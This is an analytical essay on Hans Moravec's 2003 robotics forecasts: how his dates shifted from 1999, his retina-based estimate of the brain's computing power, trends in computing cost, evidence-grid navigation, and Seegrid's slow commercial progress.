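# Hans Moravec's "Robots, After All" (2003) and what became of its forecasts

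## What Moravec forecast in 2003, and how it differed from 1999

Hans Moravec's *Robots, After All* (2003) forecast when robots would be able to take over ordinary physical work such as carrying, cleaning and tidying up. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published the article in the October 2003 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. He argued that engineers had long known how to build mechanical bodies capable of manual work, and that robots had failed because computers were too slow to perceive the world for them. Computers fast enough to do so had recently become cheap. He expected that in less than ten years robots would find their own way around factories and homes. Person-sized robots would do almost any simple chore perhaps by 2020, and robots would have humanlike minds possibly within fifty years.

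The deadlines of 2013 and 2020 have now passed. Moravec had already made much the same forecasts in "Rise of the Robots," in the December 1999 issue of *Scientific American*, but there he expected the general-purpose robot in 2010.

### Moravec and the robots of 2003

Moravec built his first robot at age ten from tin cans, batteries, lights and a motor. His doctoral work at Stanford University in the 1970s centered on the Stanford Cart, a vehicle the size of a card table that carried a television camera and was controlled by a large computer over radio. By 1980 the Cart could map obstacles and steer around them, but it took five hours to cover 30 meters, a performance Moravec (2000) later called sluglike in *Robots*.

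In 1980 Moravec moved to Carnegie Mellon's new Robotics Institute, where he worked on robot perception. His laboratory there devised the evidence grid, a map that divides space into cells and accumulates evidence on whether each cell is empty or occupied. In February 2003 he and Scott Friedman founded Seegrid to build self-navigating vehicles that use such maps in three dimensions. When he wrote the October article, he had thirty years of research behind him, but he also had a product to bring to market, which gave him a reason to think that market was close.

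The existing market was small and consisted mainly of guided vehicles, driverless industrial vehicles that follow a prepared route. Barrett Electronics introduced the first in 1954, an electric cart that pulled loads around a grocery warehouse in South Carolina. Fifty years later, many guided vehicles still followed signal-emitting wires in concrete floors. Newer ones corrected their course using magnets or checkerboard tiles, or took bearings with a laser on reflectors along the walls. In the August 2003 manuscript of *Robots, After All*, Moravec estimated that industry had used a cumulative total of about 100,000 self-guided vehicles over five decades. His 1999 figure, a "paltry" 10,000 commercial mobile robots, counted only machines then in use, so the two figures don't show tenfold growth in four years.

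Robots for offices and hospitals had sold far worse. The most successful, Bell & Howell's Mailmobile, had sold about 3,000 units since the late 1970s. It delivered office mail by following a transparent fluorescent track sprayed on the floor. Hospitals had bought a few dozen small guided vehicles to carry linens and meals. Several American start-ups of the 1980s had offered transport, cleaning and security robots that navigated by sonar and beacons. These often cost more than $50,000, plus expert installation, and no company sold more than a few dozen in a decade.

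Consumers were more willing to buy. Sony had sold hundreds of thousands of its Aibo robot dogs at over $1,000 each, and iRobot's $200 Roomba, a disk-shaped vacuum cleaner, seemed to be catching on. But the Roomba covered a floor by spiraling, following edges and backing away from drops. In *robotics*, an article he wrote for *Encyclopædia Britannica* that July, Moravec (2003) credited it with "a fraction of the wits of a beetle". He said the best coordinated behavior of the day was at RoboCup, an annual soccer tournament for robots. Almost 400 teams had signed up for the 2003 event. The leading teams could block and even pass, but he rated their play as insectlike.

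Laboratories had meanwhile built robots that map their surroundings as they go. From the mid-1990s the best of them could roam office hallways for days before getting confused, and a $5,000 laser scanner from the German company Sick had since made their maps much better. But in Moravec's experience, customers rejected even robots that worked flawlessly for a month and then wedged themselves into a corner or rolled over an employee's foot. They would forgive a lapse after six months without trouble, and he used six months as the commercial standard in both 1999 and 2003.

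### Utility robots and universal robots

Moravec measured a robot's computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, where one instruction does work like adding two ten-digit numbers. Research robots ran on about 1 MIPS for decades before the 1990s and had 1,000 by 2003. To compare robots with animals, he estimated how many instructions a program needs to do the retina's work, then scaled the result up by weight. By this method, a human brain was equivalent to almost 100 million MIPS.

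His nearest-term forecast was for what he called utility robots, which are mobile robots that do one kind of job, such as carrying or cleaning, in surroundings nobody has prepared for them. He thought 1,000 MIPS, roughly the brainpower of a guppy, would be enough to guide one reliably. Moravec (1999), in *Robots Among Us*, a manuscript from June of that year, described such machines as "less than a decade away". He repeated the phrase in *Scientific American* that December and in October 2003, so the latest date it allowed moved from 2009 to 2013. In 2003 he expected the same demand as in 1999, with jobs for these robots in hundreds of thousands of industrial sites and eventually in hundreds of millions of homes.

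The universal robot is a more ambitious machine, the size of a person and programmable for almost any simple chore. Moravec explained the name in *Hans Moravec*, an October 1997 interview on the website of the American television series NOVA. He said that a computer is a universal processor of information and that this robot would extend the same generality to the physical world. Customers would load a program for washing cars or cleaning bathrooms much as they load a spreadsheet. The robot did not need legs. In the *Britannica* article, Moravec argued that walking takes machinery tens of times more complex than rolling, and that wheeled robots would surely have the economic advantage.

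Moravec expected commerce to lead from utility robots to universal ones, with sales of each generation paying for the engineering of the next. Vacuum cleaners would acquire arms for dusting and picking things up, and larger machines with stronger arms and better sensors would follow. In *Robots*, an undated version of his talk from 2000, he forecast an intermediate step in 2015, a household machine that would have arms, run several different programs and be about as competent as a frog.

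### The four generations

Moravec forecast four generations of universal robots, which he compared in turn to a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human. In the 2003 article he kept this sequence from 1999 but changed nearly all the numbers.

| Generation | Power, 1999 (MIPS) | Power, 2003 (MIPS) | Date, as of 1999 | Date, as of 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (lizard) | 5,000 | 10,000 | 2010 | 2020 |
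| Second (mouse) | 100,000 | 300,000 | about 2020 | within about 30 years (2033) |
| Third (monkey) | 5 million | 10 million | about 2030 | within about 40 years (2043) |
| Fourth (human) | 100 million | 300 million | 2040 | within 50 years (2053) |

In *Scientific American*, Moravec dated only the lizard and human generations. The mouse and monkey dates in the 1999 column come from other statements of the same period. In the NOVA interview, he put the mouse generation at about 2020 and allowed about a decade for each step. *Progress in Robotics* (Case, 2000), a review of Moravec's book *Robot* (Moravec, 1999), also reported intervals of perhaps ten years. That puts the monkey generation at about 2030, which fits the forecast in *Robot* of human-level machines by 2040.

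A lizard-level robot would handle only the situations its program covered. In Moravec's example for NOVA, a robot putting away dishes will catch its elbow on a certain cabinet door every time if the programmer has overlooked that cabinet. He conceded that such machines would often work inefficiently or fail, but he still expected a large business in them because there was so much simple physical work to be done.

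A mouse-level robot would learn to deal with the cabinet door by trial and error. Its programs would offer alternatives for each step, such as gripping a handle underhand or overhand, each with a number for how desirable it was. Separate programs, which Moravec called conditioning modules, would detect good and bad events. Finishing a job quickly or keeping the batteries charged would raise the numbers of the choices that led there, and breaking or hitting something would lower them. An owner could also train the robot by saying "good" or "bad", as with a dog. Learning would be slow, because the robot would have to make a mistake many times before it stopped making it.

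Moravec expected monkey-level robots to make most of their mistakes in simulation. Before acting, such a robot would rehearse the task in an internal model of its surroundings, with rules of thumb for each kind of object, such as gripping an egg gently and a knife more firmly. The model would also cover what things are for, where they belong, and what the people nearby want and feel. Moravec thought this would give the robot "a kind of consciousness". If asked about the candles on a dinner table, it could consult its model and explain that it had set them out because its owner enjoys eating by candlelight and it likes to please its owner. He expected that building the simulators would take thousands of programmers.

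The monkey generation would be unable to generalize. A robot might work out that it should not turn over a glass, then have to work out the same for a jar and for a pitcher. A human-level robot would have a reasoning program as well as the simulator, and would conclude that any open container of liquid spills if turned over. Moravec took the design from one of the earliest AI programs, Herbert Gelernter's geometry prover of 1959, which tested examples on diagrams before it attempted a general proof.

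### How the dates moved

The date for the lizard generation moved by ten years and those for the later generations by about thirteen, counting from the publication of the 2003 article. The later dates are less firm, however. In a chart caption in the same article, Moravec expected robots to reach human-scale intelligence before 2050, at least three years ahead of the fifty-year limit in his main text. In the *Britannica* article, three months earlier, he had put the mouse generation within a decade of the first, the monkey generation at 2040 and the human one before mid-century. Both articles give 2020 for the first universal robots, and it is the only calendar year he attached to a generation in the main text of the October article. It is therefore the fairest date to hold him to, though he qualified it with "perhaps".

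Moravec's date for universal robots had been moving since before 1999. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) expected a thousandfold rise in computing power over the following decade to make machines with reptile-like senses and movement possible, which points to about 2001. By 1997 he was saying 2010. He changed this to 2020 in the autumn of 2000, but he did not use that date consistently. The slides for his October talk that year showed universal robots at 2020, with computers running at tens of thousands of MIPS, while in the abstract he promised them "sometime after 2010". Two months later, in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) returned to 2010 and 5,000 MIPS.

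Moravec gave another date in Christopher's interview *Hans Moravec*, which was in circulation by November 2001, when Molloy (2001) posted a copy in *Robots Rising*. Moravec said that by 2018 there should be a first generation of rigidly programmed universal robots, and the beginnings of a second that would learn "like Skinner's rats", by reward and punishment. He also expected the first specialized utility robots to be crawling around many homes by 2008.

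Moravec gave no reason for the ten-year delay. The higher computing requirements cannot account for it. He reported that computing power for a given price had doubled every year in the 1990s, and at that pace doubling the requirement would add one year and tripling it about nineteen months. His estimate of the human brain's computing power was still almost 100 million MIPS in 2003, although he now assigned 300 million to the human-level robot without explaining the threefold margin. By his figures, the gap between personal computers and the brain had meanwhile shrunk from a factor of a million to a factor of 100,000.

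Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, reviewed how his forecasts of human-level machines had changed since the 1970s. In 1974 he had thought an Apollo-scale effort could provide the necessary computing power in about ten years. When no such effort came, he postponed the date, and he later raised his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain. This explains the changes in his human-level date up to his 1999 book, but he did not discuss the first generation of robots or its move from 2010 to 2020.

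The reason is probably commercial, though this is a guess. His sequence depended on early products paying for later ones, and the early products were late. In October 2000 he expected a first product within three years, a "navigation head" with cameras that would fit onto existing industrial vehicles. Three years later, Seegrid's planned first product was a self-navigating cart, which he described as about a year away.

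In November 1998, the website Robot Books.com asked Moravec about this pattern in *Interview with Hans Moravec*. The interviewer said that he had placed human-level robots forty years ahead in 1988 and was still placing them forty years ahead, and compared his forecast to fusion power, which always seems to be thirty years off. Moravec answered "Patience," and said that fusion now seemed only ten years away. By 2003, his estimate for human-level robots had grown to fifty years.

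Much of the 2003 article reuses older text with new dates and MIPS figures, so the 2020 date appears in an argument that Moravec originally wrote to support 2010. The account of AI laboratories stagnating on slow computers, the retina comparison and the description of the four generations all follow the June 1999 manuscript, often word for word. The passages on guided vehicles, the Mailmobile and RoboCup closely match the *Britannica* article. The new material is mostly about navigation: the Sick scanner, improvements to the three-dimensional maps, and Seegrid.

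Moravec did cut some of his boldest passages in 2003. In 1999 he had been "sure" that human-level robots would outperform people in every field, and had foreseen corporations without human employees and robot scientists responsible for most of what science would know in 2050. In 2003 he called the robots only "intellectually formidable". He also left out a more useful passage, in which he had told *Scientific American* readers what would prove him wrong. If greater computing power did not eventually bring humanlike abilities, he had written, people would someday find particular animal or human skills that robots could not master even with enough power to match the whole brain. He saw no evidence of such a skill in 1999.

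## Does computing power set the pace of robotics?

Moravec's case for his forecasts rests on four premises:

1. Robotics stalled because researchers' computers stayed near 1 MIPS until about 1990.
2. Judging by the retina, a human brain does work worth almost 100 million MIPS.
3. The price of computing will keep falling until robots can carry that much.
4. Once computers are fast enough, people will find the programs.

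The first three have held up fairly well, at least as rough estimates. Most of the trouble is with the fourth.

### The years at 1 MIPS

Between 1960 and 1990, computers became about 100,000 times more powerful, while AI programs kept running at about 1 MIPS. Moravec (1998) explained in *Power and Presence* that research budgets had fallen as fast as the price of computing power. In the mid-1960s, defense money gave AI researchers access to $10 million machines. They had $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later in that decade. Their computing power started to rise only after they had moved to personal computers costing a few thousand dollars. It reached 10 MIPS in 1993 and passed 100 MIPS in 1997.

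At 1 MIPS, a robot vision program took seconds to scan a single image and hours to do any serious analysis. Supercomputers were faster, but Moravec put their cost at $500 an hour or more, while a robot's computer could at best replace a driver whose work was worth perhaps $10 an hour.

Computer chess is a useful comparison because computer companies lent chess programmers their largest machines for the publicity. Chess programs improved steadily from 1956 until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program spends about 16,000 instructions on each. From this, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, calculated that Deep Blue was worth about 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was one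 thirtieth efficient at chess and counted this as support for the brain figure, but he had no independent evidence for that efficiency.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whose computer was supposed to set the pace. If it was the typical researcher's, he pointed out, the field could speed up by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. Moravec answered that giving all the equipment to 1 percent of the laboratories would put them about seven years ahead, but that the political fallout would probably cost the field 90 percent of its funding.

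In his simple model, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have enough computing power for human-level AI in year 20, and ten researchers with $10 million machines would have it in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then. This is a large concession, because it means that both labor and computing power limit progress. Still, slow computers explain much of the stall in robot vision, where researchers could hardly run an experiment.

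### The retina comparison

Moravec chose the retina because biologists know roughly what it does and roboticists have programs that do something similar. Its processing circuitry weighs about 0.02 gram and detects edges and motion in about a million small regions of the image, about ten times a second, for a total of 10 million detections a second. In 1999 Moravec estimated that an efficient program needs at least 100 instructions per detection, so matching the circuitry would take 1,000 MIPS. A 1,500-gram brain is 75,000 times heavier, so scaling by weight gives 75 million MIPS, which he rounded up to 100 million.

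In 2003 Moravec raised his estimate of the number of instructions needed for a detection to "a few hundred", but he kept his figure of 50,000 MIPS per gram of nervous tissue, which corresponds to 100 instructions. Using 200 to 500 instructions would put the whole brain at 150 to 375 million MIPS. At 400 the total is exactly 300 million, the power he assigned to the human-level robot, which may be the source of his unexplained threefold margin. If computing power doubled annually, none of these changes would move his dates by much more than two years.

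The step from the retina to the whole brain is shakier, and Moravec called it "a risky extrapolation". In the mid-1980s he scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10 million MIPS. He later explained that he scaled up by volume instead for his 1999 book, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. That change alone multiplied the estimate by ten.

Anders Sandberg, another contributor to the peer commentary, thought neuron counts were the better guide. By his count the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which implies 1 to 10 million MIPS. He mistakenly wrote that this made Moravec's figure too small, when it would make it too large. He also counted the signals that pass between columns of neurons in the cortex, and got 10 billion MIPS. His estimates therefore ran from a hundredth of Moravec's figure to a hundred times as much.

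Moravec replied that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, so it should maximize computation per unit of volume, however many neurons that takes. He admitted that the retina could mislead in either direction. It has to be thin and transparent, which may have led evolution to pack it more densely than ordinary brain tissue, or may instead have limited how much computation it can do.

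The answer also depends on how closely a program has to imitate the brain. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) said that his figure of 100 million MIPS assumed a program that reproduces what groups of a few hundred neurons accomplish, and that representing every neuron might take far more. His figure is roughly equivalent to 10^14 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists estimates by Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom for simulating a brain in detail, which range from 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons to 10^25 for a simulation that includes the cells' metabolism.

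Later estimates of the computing power needed to match what a brain can do are closer to Moravec's. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) draws on conversations with more than 30 experts and gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s as a plausible range. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough. He gave less weight to scaling up from the retina, partly because the rest of the brain may work differently. Markus Meister, a neuroscientist at Caltech, was more sympathetic to that method. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019), he described the retina as probably the best understood part of the brain and no simpler than other neural circuits. He would accept an estimate scaled up from it as an upper limit.

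Moravec's figure is toward the low end of Carlsmith's range. If the true requirement is ten times higher, computers reach it a little over three doublings later, a delay of only three to five years.

### The falling price of computing

Moravec saw a 100,000-fold gap between the personal computers of 2003 and the brain. Closing it requires about 17 doublings, which would take 17 years at the 1990s pace of one a year, or 25 years at the 1980s pace of one every 18 months. Moravec wrote that it would take "perhaps 20 or 30 more years at the present pace", which is longer than the 17 years implied by his own figure for that pace.

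He also estimated how long the remaining engineering would take by comparing it with evolution. Animals with nervous systems appeared about 550 million years ago, and brains like a guppy's about 200 million years later. He reckoned that robots had made similar progress in about 20 years, so the remaining 350 million years of human ancestry should take them 35. This estimate depends on the 20-year figure. Moravec had by then worked on robot perception for more than 30 years, and using 30 years instead of 20 would raise the estimate from 35 years to about 52.

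The 2003 article therefore contains several dates for matching human abilities:

| Basis | Years from 2003 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 17 doublings, one a year | 17 | 2020 |
| 17 doublings, one every 18 months | 25 | 2028 |
| Moravec's own range for closing the gap | 20 to 30 | 2023 to 2033 |
| Analogy with evolution | 35 | 2038 |
| Caption to the chart of computing power | up to 47 | before 2050 |
| Human-level robot, main text | up to 50 | by 2053 |

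The early dates are for affordable hardware and the last is for a working robot, so Moravec allowed at least twenty years for everything else. His nearer forecast, a universal robot in 2020, also allowed extra time. The robot needed 10,000 MIPS, ten times what a personal computer had in 2003. At one doubling a year, personal computers would reach that in 2007. The other thirteen years must have been for engineering, programming and building a market, so computing power did not set the date even in his own forecast.

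Computing kept getting cheaper. In 2020, Carlsmith put Nvidia's V100, a graphics chip for data centers, at about 100 trillion operations a second for about $10,000, or 10 trillion for $1,000. If a 1,000-MIPS computer cost about $1,000 in 2003, the amount of computing that money bought had grown 10,000-fold, doubling about every 15 months. Graphics cards for video games offered even more computing for the money. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 3080, launched in September 2020 at a list price of $699, could perform more than 100 trillion low-precision operations a second. By that count, $1,000 bought the computing power Moravec attributed to the human brain by 2020, about ten years earlier than he had predicted in 2004.

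But an operation on a graphics chip differs from an instruction in Moravec's MIPS. He took his MIPS ratings from standard test programs that exercise a computer's memory as well as its arithmetic, so they show roughly how fast an ordinary program runs. A graphics chip's rating is a peak speed, which the chip reaches only when thousands of its circuits perform the same kind of arithmetic at once and its memory supplies the numbers fast enough. Precision also differs, since Moravec's standard instruction adds ten-digit numbers, while a 16-bit floating-point number holds only about three digits.

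In 1992 Moravec tried to run his mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. He told Hanson that he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, because the processors spent so long passing data to each other. That was about twice the 20 MIPS he got from the ordinary workstation on his desk.

Some robot programs, however, suit graphics chips very well. Finding edges means repeating the same short calculation across an image, and the neural networks that robots now use for vision consist mostly of many multiplications and additions. In the same 1998 exchange, the systems architect Dan Clemmensen suggested that specialized circuits might bring human-level hardware sooner than general-purpose computers would. Moravec agreed that graphics hardware was a strong example, but thought its advantage might be brief. The advantage has lasted, and it accounts for much of the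 cheap computing now available to robots.

The computers on board robots have improved just as much. In 2004 the computers in Seegrid's vehicles performed about a billion operations a second. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots released in August 2025, is rated at about 2,000 trillion. That rating is for 4-bit numbers and assumes the chip can skip half the work. With 8-bit numbers and no skipping, it performs about 500 trillion, still five times Moravec's figure for the human brain. Dividing by a hundred to allow for the difference between peak and ordinary performance leaves 5 trillion, or 5 million MIPS. That is a twentieth of his figure for the brain but 500 times what he thought a universal robot needed.

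### Finding the programs

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser at Stanford, rejected an early version of the argument from computing power. Moravec made it in a May 1976 essay, *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, which proposed a millionfold increase in processing power. McCarthy (1976) replied the same month in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. He saw no guarantee that the ideas AI had at the time would produce human-level intelligence or vision, even with a billion times the power. He thought the computers of 1976 might be enough if programmed well enough, though he allowed that the shortest path might include Moravec's millionfold increase.

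McCarthy also proposed testing on a single picture whether brute force could solve vision. By Moravec's estimates, a computer of the day would need 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, to process one picture fully, and a newer model would need nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if brute force worked, he should have been able to demonstrate it.

McCarthy's objection is a good one, because a slow computer can still run the right program slowly. But finding that program takes many runs. In his 1998 paper, Moravec mentioned programs that took about an hour at 10 MIPS to pick out objects in clutter, and said that research careers were too short for much more elaborate experiments. He did not offer this as an answer to McCarthy, but it is probably the best one available. Faster computers let researchers make more attempts, and they let learning programs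 adjust settings that would overwhelm a programmer.

In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), Moravec replied directly to the view that existing hardware was sufficient. He granted that this could seem plausible for reasoning but called it "preposterous for sensing". Eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second, and programs interpret even small pieces of it by weighing thousands or millions of hypotheses.

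Hanson's second question in 1998 was harder to answer. Moravec's examples of progress, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they knew the work needed fast computers. Those researchers had chosen problems where they thought programs mainly lacked knowledge about the world, which someone would have to supply. Hanson saw no reason for progress on those problems to follow computer speed.

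Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". When Hanson pressed him on how anyone would acquire that knowledge, he said that other bottlenecks would appear if computing suddenly became abundant, but he still considered computing power "the pacing factor for AI". He expected larger systems to need far more experimentation and data gathering, and hoped that a growing robot industry would pay for it.

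Moravec was confident that trial and error would eventually succeed in robotics because evolution had already produced human intelligence that way. He estimated that this took no more than about 10^18 survival experiments, and that engineers had already repeated much of the early part. The comparison holds only if robot makers can run enough experiments of their own and buyers will pay for the half-competent machines built along the way.

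Moravec's earlier record should have made him more cautious. The thousandfold increase in computing power he predicted in 1991 came on time, with high-end desktop computers near 1,000 MIPS by 1999, but the reptile-like robots did not.

The best evidence for Moravec's view comes from deep learning, in which a program learns by adjusting a very large number of settings to fit examples. The 1998 paper came close to describing how developers now do this. Moravec predicted that large computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as anything a robot could carry, would process the training examples, and manufacturers would copy the results into many robots with smaller processors.

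Scott Alexander reviewed a similar, later forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had estimated when developers could afford enough computing to train AI with human-level abilities, partly by comparison with the brain. Her central date was in the 2050s. Alexander concluded that AI had indeed improved since 2020 mainly by using more computing, but that her date now looked about twenty years too late. The computing used in the largest training runs had grown about 3.6-fold a year, partly because companies spent more on it. Better methods had also made each unit of computing about three times as effective every year, while Cotra had expected a gain of about 30 percent a year.

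By those figures, better programs contributed almost as much as additional computing. That supports Moravec's belief that scale matters more than most AI researchers thought, but it doesn't support a forecast based on hardware alone. The retina comparison also leaves out the computation needed for training. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition program that took about a billion times as much computation to train as it uses to classify one picture. Training also requires examples, which are particularly hard to get for robots that handle things.

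The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, warns against this style of forecasting by opening with an imaginary Moravec who predicts human-level AI for about 2010. This is unfair to the real Moravec, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* put human-level machines about forty years ahead, near 2028. He did expect a $10 million supercomputer to have the necessary computing power before 2010. Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, repeated the 2010 date for human-level AI but judged that Moravec had the processing power "almost exactly right".

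Moravec's test from 1999 was whether any skill would still be beyond robots with the computing power of a whole brain. He set no deadline, and robots might lack a skill for years because nobody had built a good enough hand or collected enough examples. Such a delay would not reveal a "missing principle", his term for an ability that brains have and computers lack, but it would show that something other than computing power was setting the pace. Robots long ago passed the 10,000 MIPS that he thought would be enough for simple chores.

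## Robots that find their own way in warehouses and homes

Moravec's forecasts about navigation had the earliest dates, and they are specific enough to check. In 2003 he expected utility robots with 1,000 MIPS of computing power in less than a decade. He expected Seegrid's first product, a light-duty cart provisionally named the SG-100, in about a year. The cameras and computers for three-dimensional navigation cost several thousand dollars per robot, but he expected them to reach consumer prices within ten years. He asked readers to imagine a small vacuum cleaner that learned its way around a home, cleaned while people were out, recharged itself and emptied its own dust container at a docking station.

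By 2013 companies were selling warehouse vehicles and vacuum cleaners that found their own way. But Seegrid's vehicle was several years late, and the vacuum cleaners relied on cheap lasers, which Moravec had not expected.

### Six months without a failure

In a September 2002 letter to possible partners, Moravec traced his six-month standard of reliability to his years at Denning Mobile Robotics. He joined the company as a founder and director in 1983, though he worried that the effort was premature. It built several dozen security, transport and cleaning robots, worth about $50,000 each, and closed in 1995 without ever making a profit.

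Guided vehicles could run for months between errors because they followed a prepared route. A robot without one must work out where it is and can get lost. In *To See the World*, Moravec (2004) recorded how far his robots traveled between such mistakes. The Stanford Cart of 1980 got lost about every 20 meters, while a 1990 robot that made flat maps from sonar readings failed about every 1,000 meters. In 1999 and 2002 he had put the Cart's figure at 100 meters, so the improvement was between tenfold and fiftyfold.

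Even 1,000 meters was far too short. At two feet per second, a slow walk, a robot covers that distance in under half an hour. If it moved eight hours a day, five days a week, it would travel more than 2,000 kilometers in six months.

Moravec doubted that flat maps would ever be good enough. On a flat map, one stretch of hallway looks much like another, and anything above or below the height of the sensor is missing. In his 1999 funding proposal, *Robust Navigation by Probabilistic Volumetric Sensing*, he argued that three-dimensional maps probably would be good enough because they hold about 1,000 times as much information. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded the work with $970,000 over three and a half years, according to *You, Robot*, Walter's 2005 profile of Moravec for *Scientific American*.

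### How an evidence grid works

An evidence grid combines many unreliable measurements into a reliable map. Each cell holds a number that starts at zero, rises with evidence that the cell is occupied and falls with evidence that it is empty. Moravec's 1996 test used a grid 6 meters long, 6 meters wide and 2 meters high, with about four million cells, each a little over 2 centimeters across.

The measurements come from pairs of cameras. A nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one, so the program matches a feature in both images and calculates its distance from the shift. It then traces a ray from the camera to the feature. The cells along the ray are probably empty, since a solid object there would have blocked the view, and the cell at the end is probably occupied.

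Some of these matches are wrong, but later readings tend to cancel the errors. *DARPA MARS program research progress* (Moravec, 2000) describes a version in which a full-strength reading added 100 points at the far end of the ray. Subtracting 12 to 15 points from each cell along the way worked best in early tests. If a bad match puts 100 points in an empty spot, seven later rays through that spot, at 15 points each, will cancel it. A real table's edge keeps gaining points as the robot views it from new positions.

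The points are logarithms of odds. Suppose a reading is three times as likely when a cell is occupied as when it is empty. One such reading triples the odds that the cell is occupied, and two raise even odds to nine to one, or a probability of 90 percent. Adding logarithms gives the same answer as multiplying odds and takes less computing. Martin and Moravec set out the probability theory in *Robot Evidence Grids* (1996) while extending the method from flat maps with thousands of cells to three-dimensional maps with millions. Adding the points assumes that the errors in the readings are independent. Readings from one position often share an error, so the robot needs to take readings from several.

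The sensor model sets how much each reading counts, and Moravec tuned it by coloring the map. For each trial setting, the program built a grid and projected the original camera images onto its occupied cells. If a cell matches part of a real red chair, every image colors it about the same red. If a cell is occupied in the map but empty in the room, it takes the color of the background, which differs from one angle to the next. If the chair is missing from the map, its red falls on the wall behind it, in a different place for each camera position. Both mistakes make the colors disagree, so the program searched for the settings with the least disagreement, and nobody had to measure the room by hand.

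At first, the program got an exceptionally good score by removing most of the room from the map. The colors of the missing objects then often had no background to fall on, so they incurred no penalty. Moravec fixed this by surrounding the grid with a distant layer of cells, which he called "Sky," to catch the stray colors. Later runs scored best when the program assumed that every cell was occupied until a ray had passed through it. The resulting maps included horizontal shelves that the two cameras had been unable to detect directly.

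Moravec based his figure of 1,000 MIPS on the speed of his own program as well as the comparison with a guppy. His 1996 program took just under five seconds to process a pair of images at 100 MIPS, so 1,000 MIPS would cut that to about half a second, fast enough for a robot moving at a slow walk. In the early 1990s he had guessed that three-dimensional mapping would need 10,000 MIPS. Then in 1992 he found shortcuts that made the program about 100 times faster than he had expected. Hardware that doubled in speed every year would have taken almost seven years to achieve the same gain. By 2004 he was allowing 2,000 MIPS for Seegrid's first industrial vehicles, so his estimate for navigation was about right.

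### Seegrid's first twenty years

Seegrid did not have its cart on sale within a year, and in January 2005 Walter was still describing its vehicles as prototypes. The trade journalist Bob Trebilcock saw them at the ProMat trade fair in 2007, along with robots from Kiva Systems and RMT Robotics. In *Taking a look at the current state of robotics* (2022), he recalled that they moved around their booths like oversized toys and were the hit of the show, although hardly anyone knew what to do with them.

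Seegrid (2008) introduced the GT3, a tow tractor, in March 2008 and named three customers: the supermarket chain Giant Eagle, Daimler Trucks and the logistics company GENCO. The next month, Seegrid (2008) gave the GT3's capacity as 3,000 pounds and called it the company's first vision-guided robot, so the light-duty SG-100 probably never went on sale. The company history in Seegrid's *Trusted Autonomy for the Real World* dates the tow tractor to 2009. By either date, the first product was at least three years late.

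Installation was as easy as Moravec had promised, since a worker only had to walk the vehicle along its route once. In early 2009 a Seegrid executive told the trade magazine DC Velocity that the robots cost a third as much as a guided vehicle, and that a customer using them to haul trash had recovered the price in less than a year. But the robots repeated the routes they had learned and stopped for people in their path instead of steering around them. The executive expected the next generation to go around obstacles. Seegrid was also planning a home companion robot for about 2015, but its company history lists only industrial products.

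Seegrid's sales were slow. Levin's *Robots Already Are Driving Vehicles for a Supermarket* (*Fortune*, November 2015) reported that the company had sold about 300 machines at $100,000 each. According to Seegrid's own history, it sold its hundredth vehicle that year. Seegrid also supplied navigation equipment for other manufacturers' vehicles, so the *Fortune* figure may include machines that the company's own count leaves out.

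The mileage figures conflict too. In 2013 Carnegie Mellon University credited Seegrid's robots with millions of miles in warehouses and factories, but Seegrid says they reached their first million in 2018. In both cases the company's later and lower figures are probably more reliable, because a business has little reason to understate its own success.

By then Seegrid had nearly failed. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2014 with more than $45 million in debt (Robohub, *Seegrid files for Chapter 11 protection*, 2014) and kept operating on a loan from Giant Eagle, its largest shareholder. A judge approved its reorganization in January 2015 (Robohub, *Seegrid reorganization plan okayed by judge*).

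Seegrid introduced a self-driving lift truck in 2022, and its vehicles passed 15 million miles in 2023, five years after their first million. That mileage is good evidence that the navigation works in ordinary factories, but Seegrid has published no failure rate to compare with the six-month standard. The best sign that the vehicles were reliable enough is that Daimler, an early customer with no stake in the company, was still on its customer list in 2015. Seegrid (2024) reported more than 200 sites, a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands that Moravec thought could use such robots.

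Moravec believed that robots would have to navigate the world as it was, because it could not be adapted to them. Kiva had more commercial success by adapting the warehouse to its robots, which carried shelves of goods to workers and navigated by reading coded stickers on the floor of an area closed to people. Amazon bought the company in 2012 for almost $800 million and built its warehouse robot fleet around Kiva's design. In a large new warehouse, the stickers cost little compared with the labor they saved, so robots that could work without them had less of an advantage there than Moravec had expected. His approach suits older buildings and mixed traffic better.

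### The vacuum cleaner that learns the home

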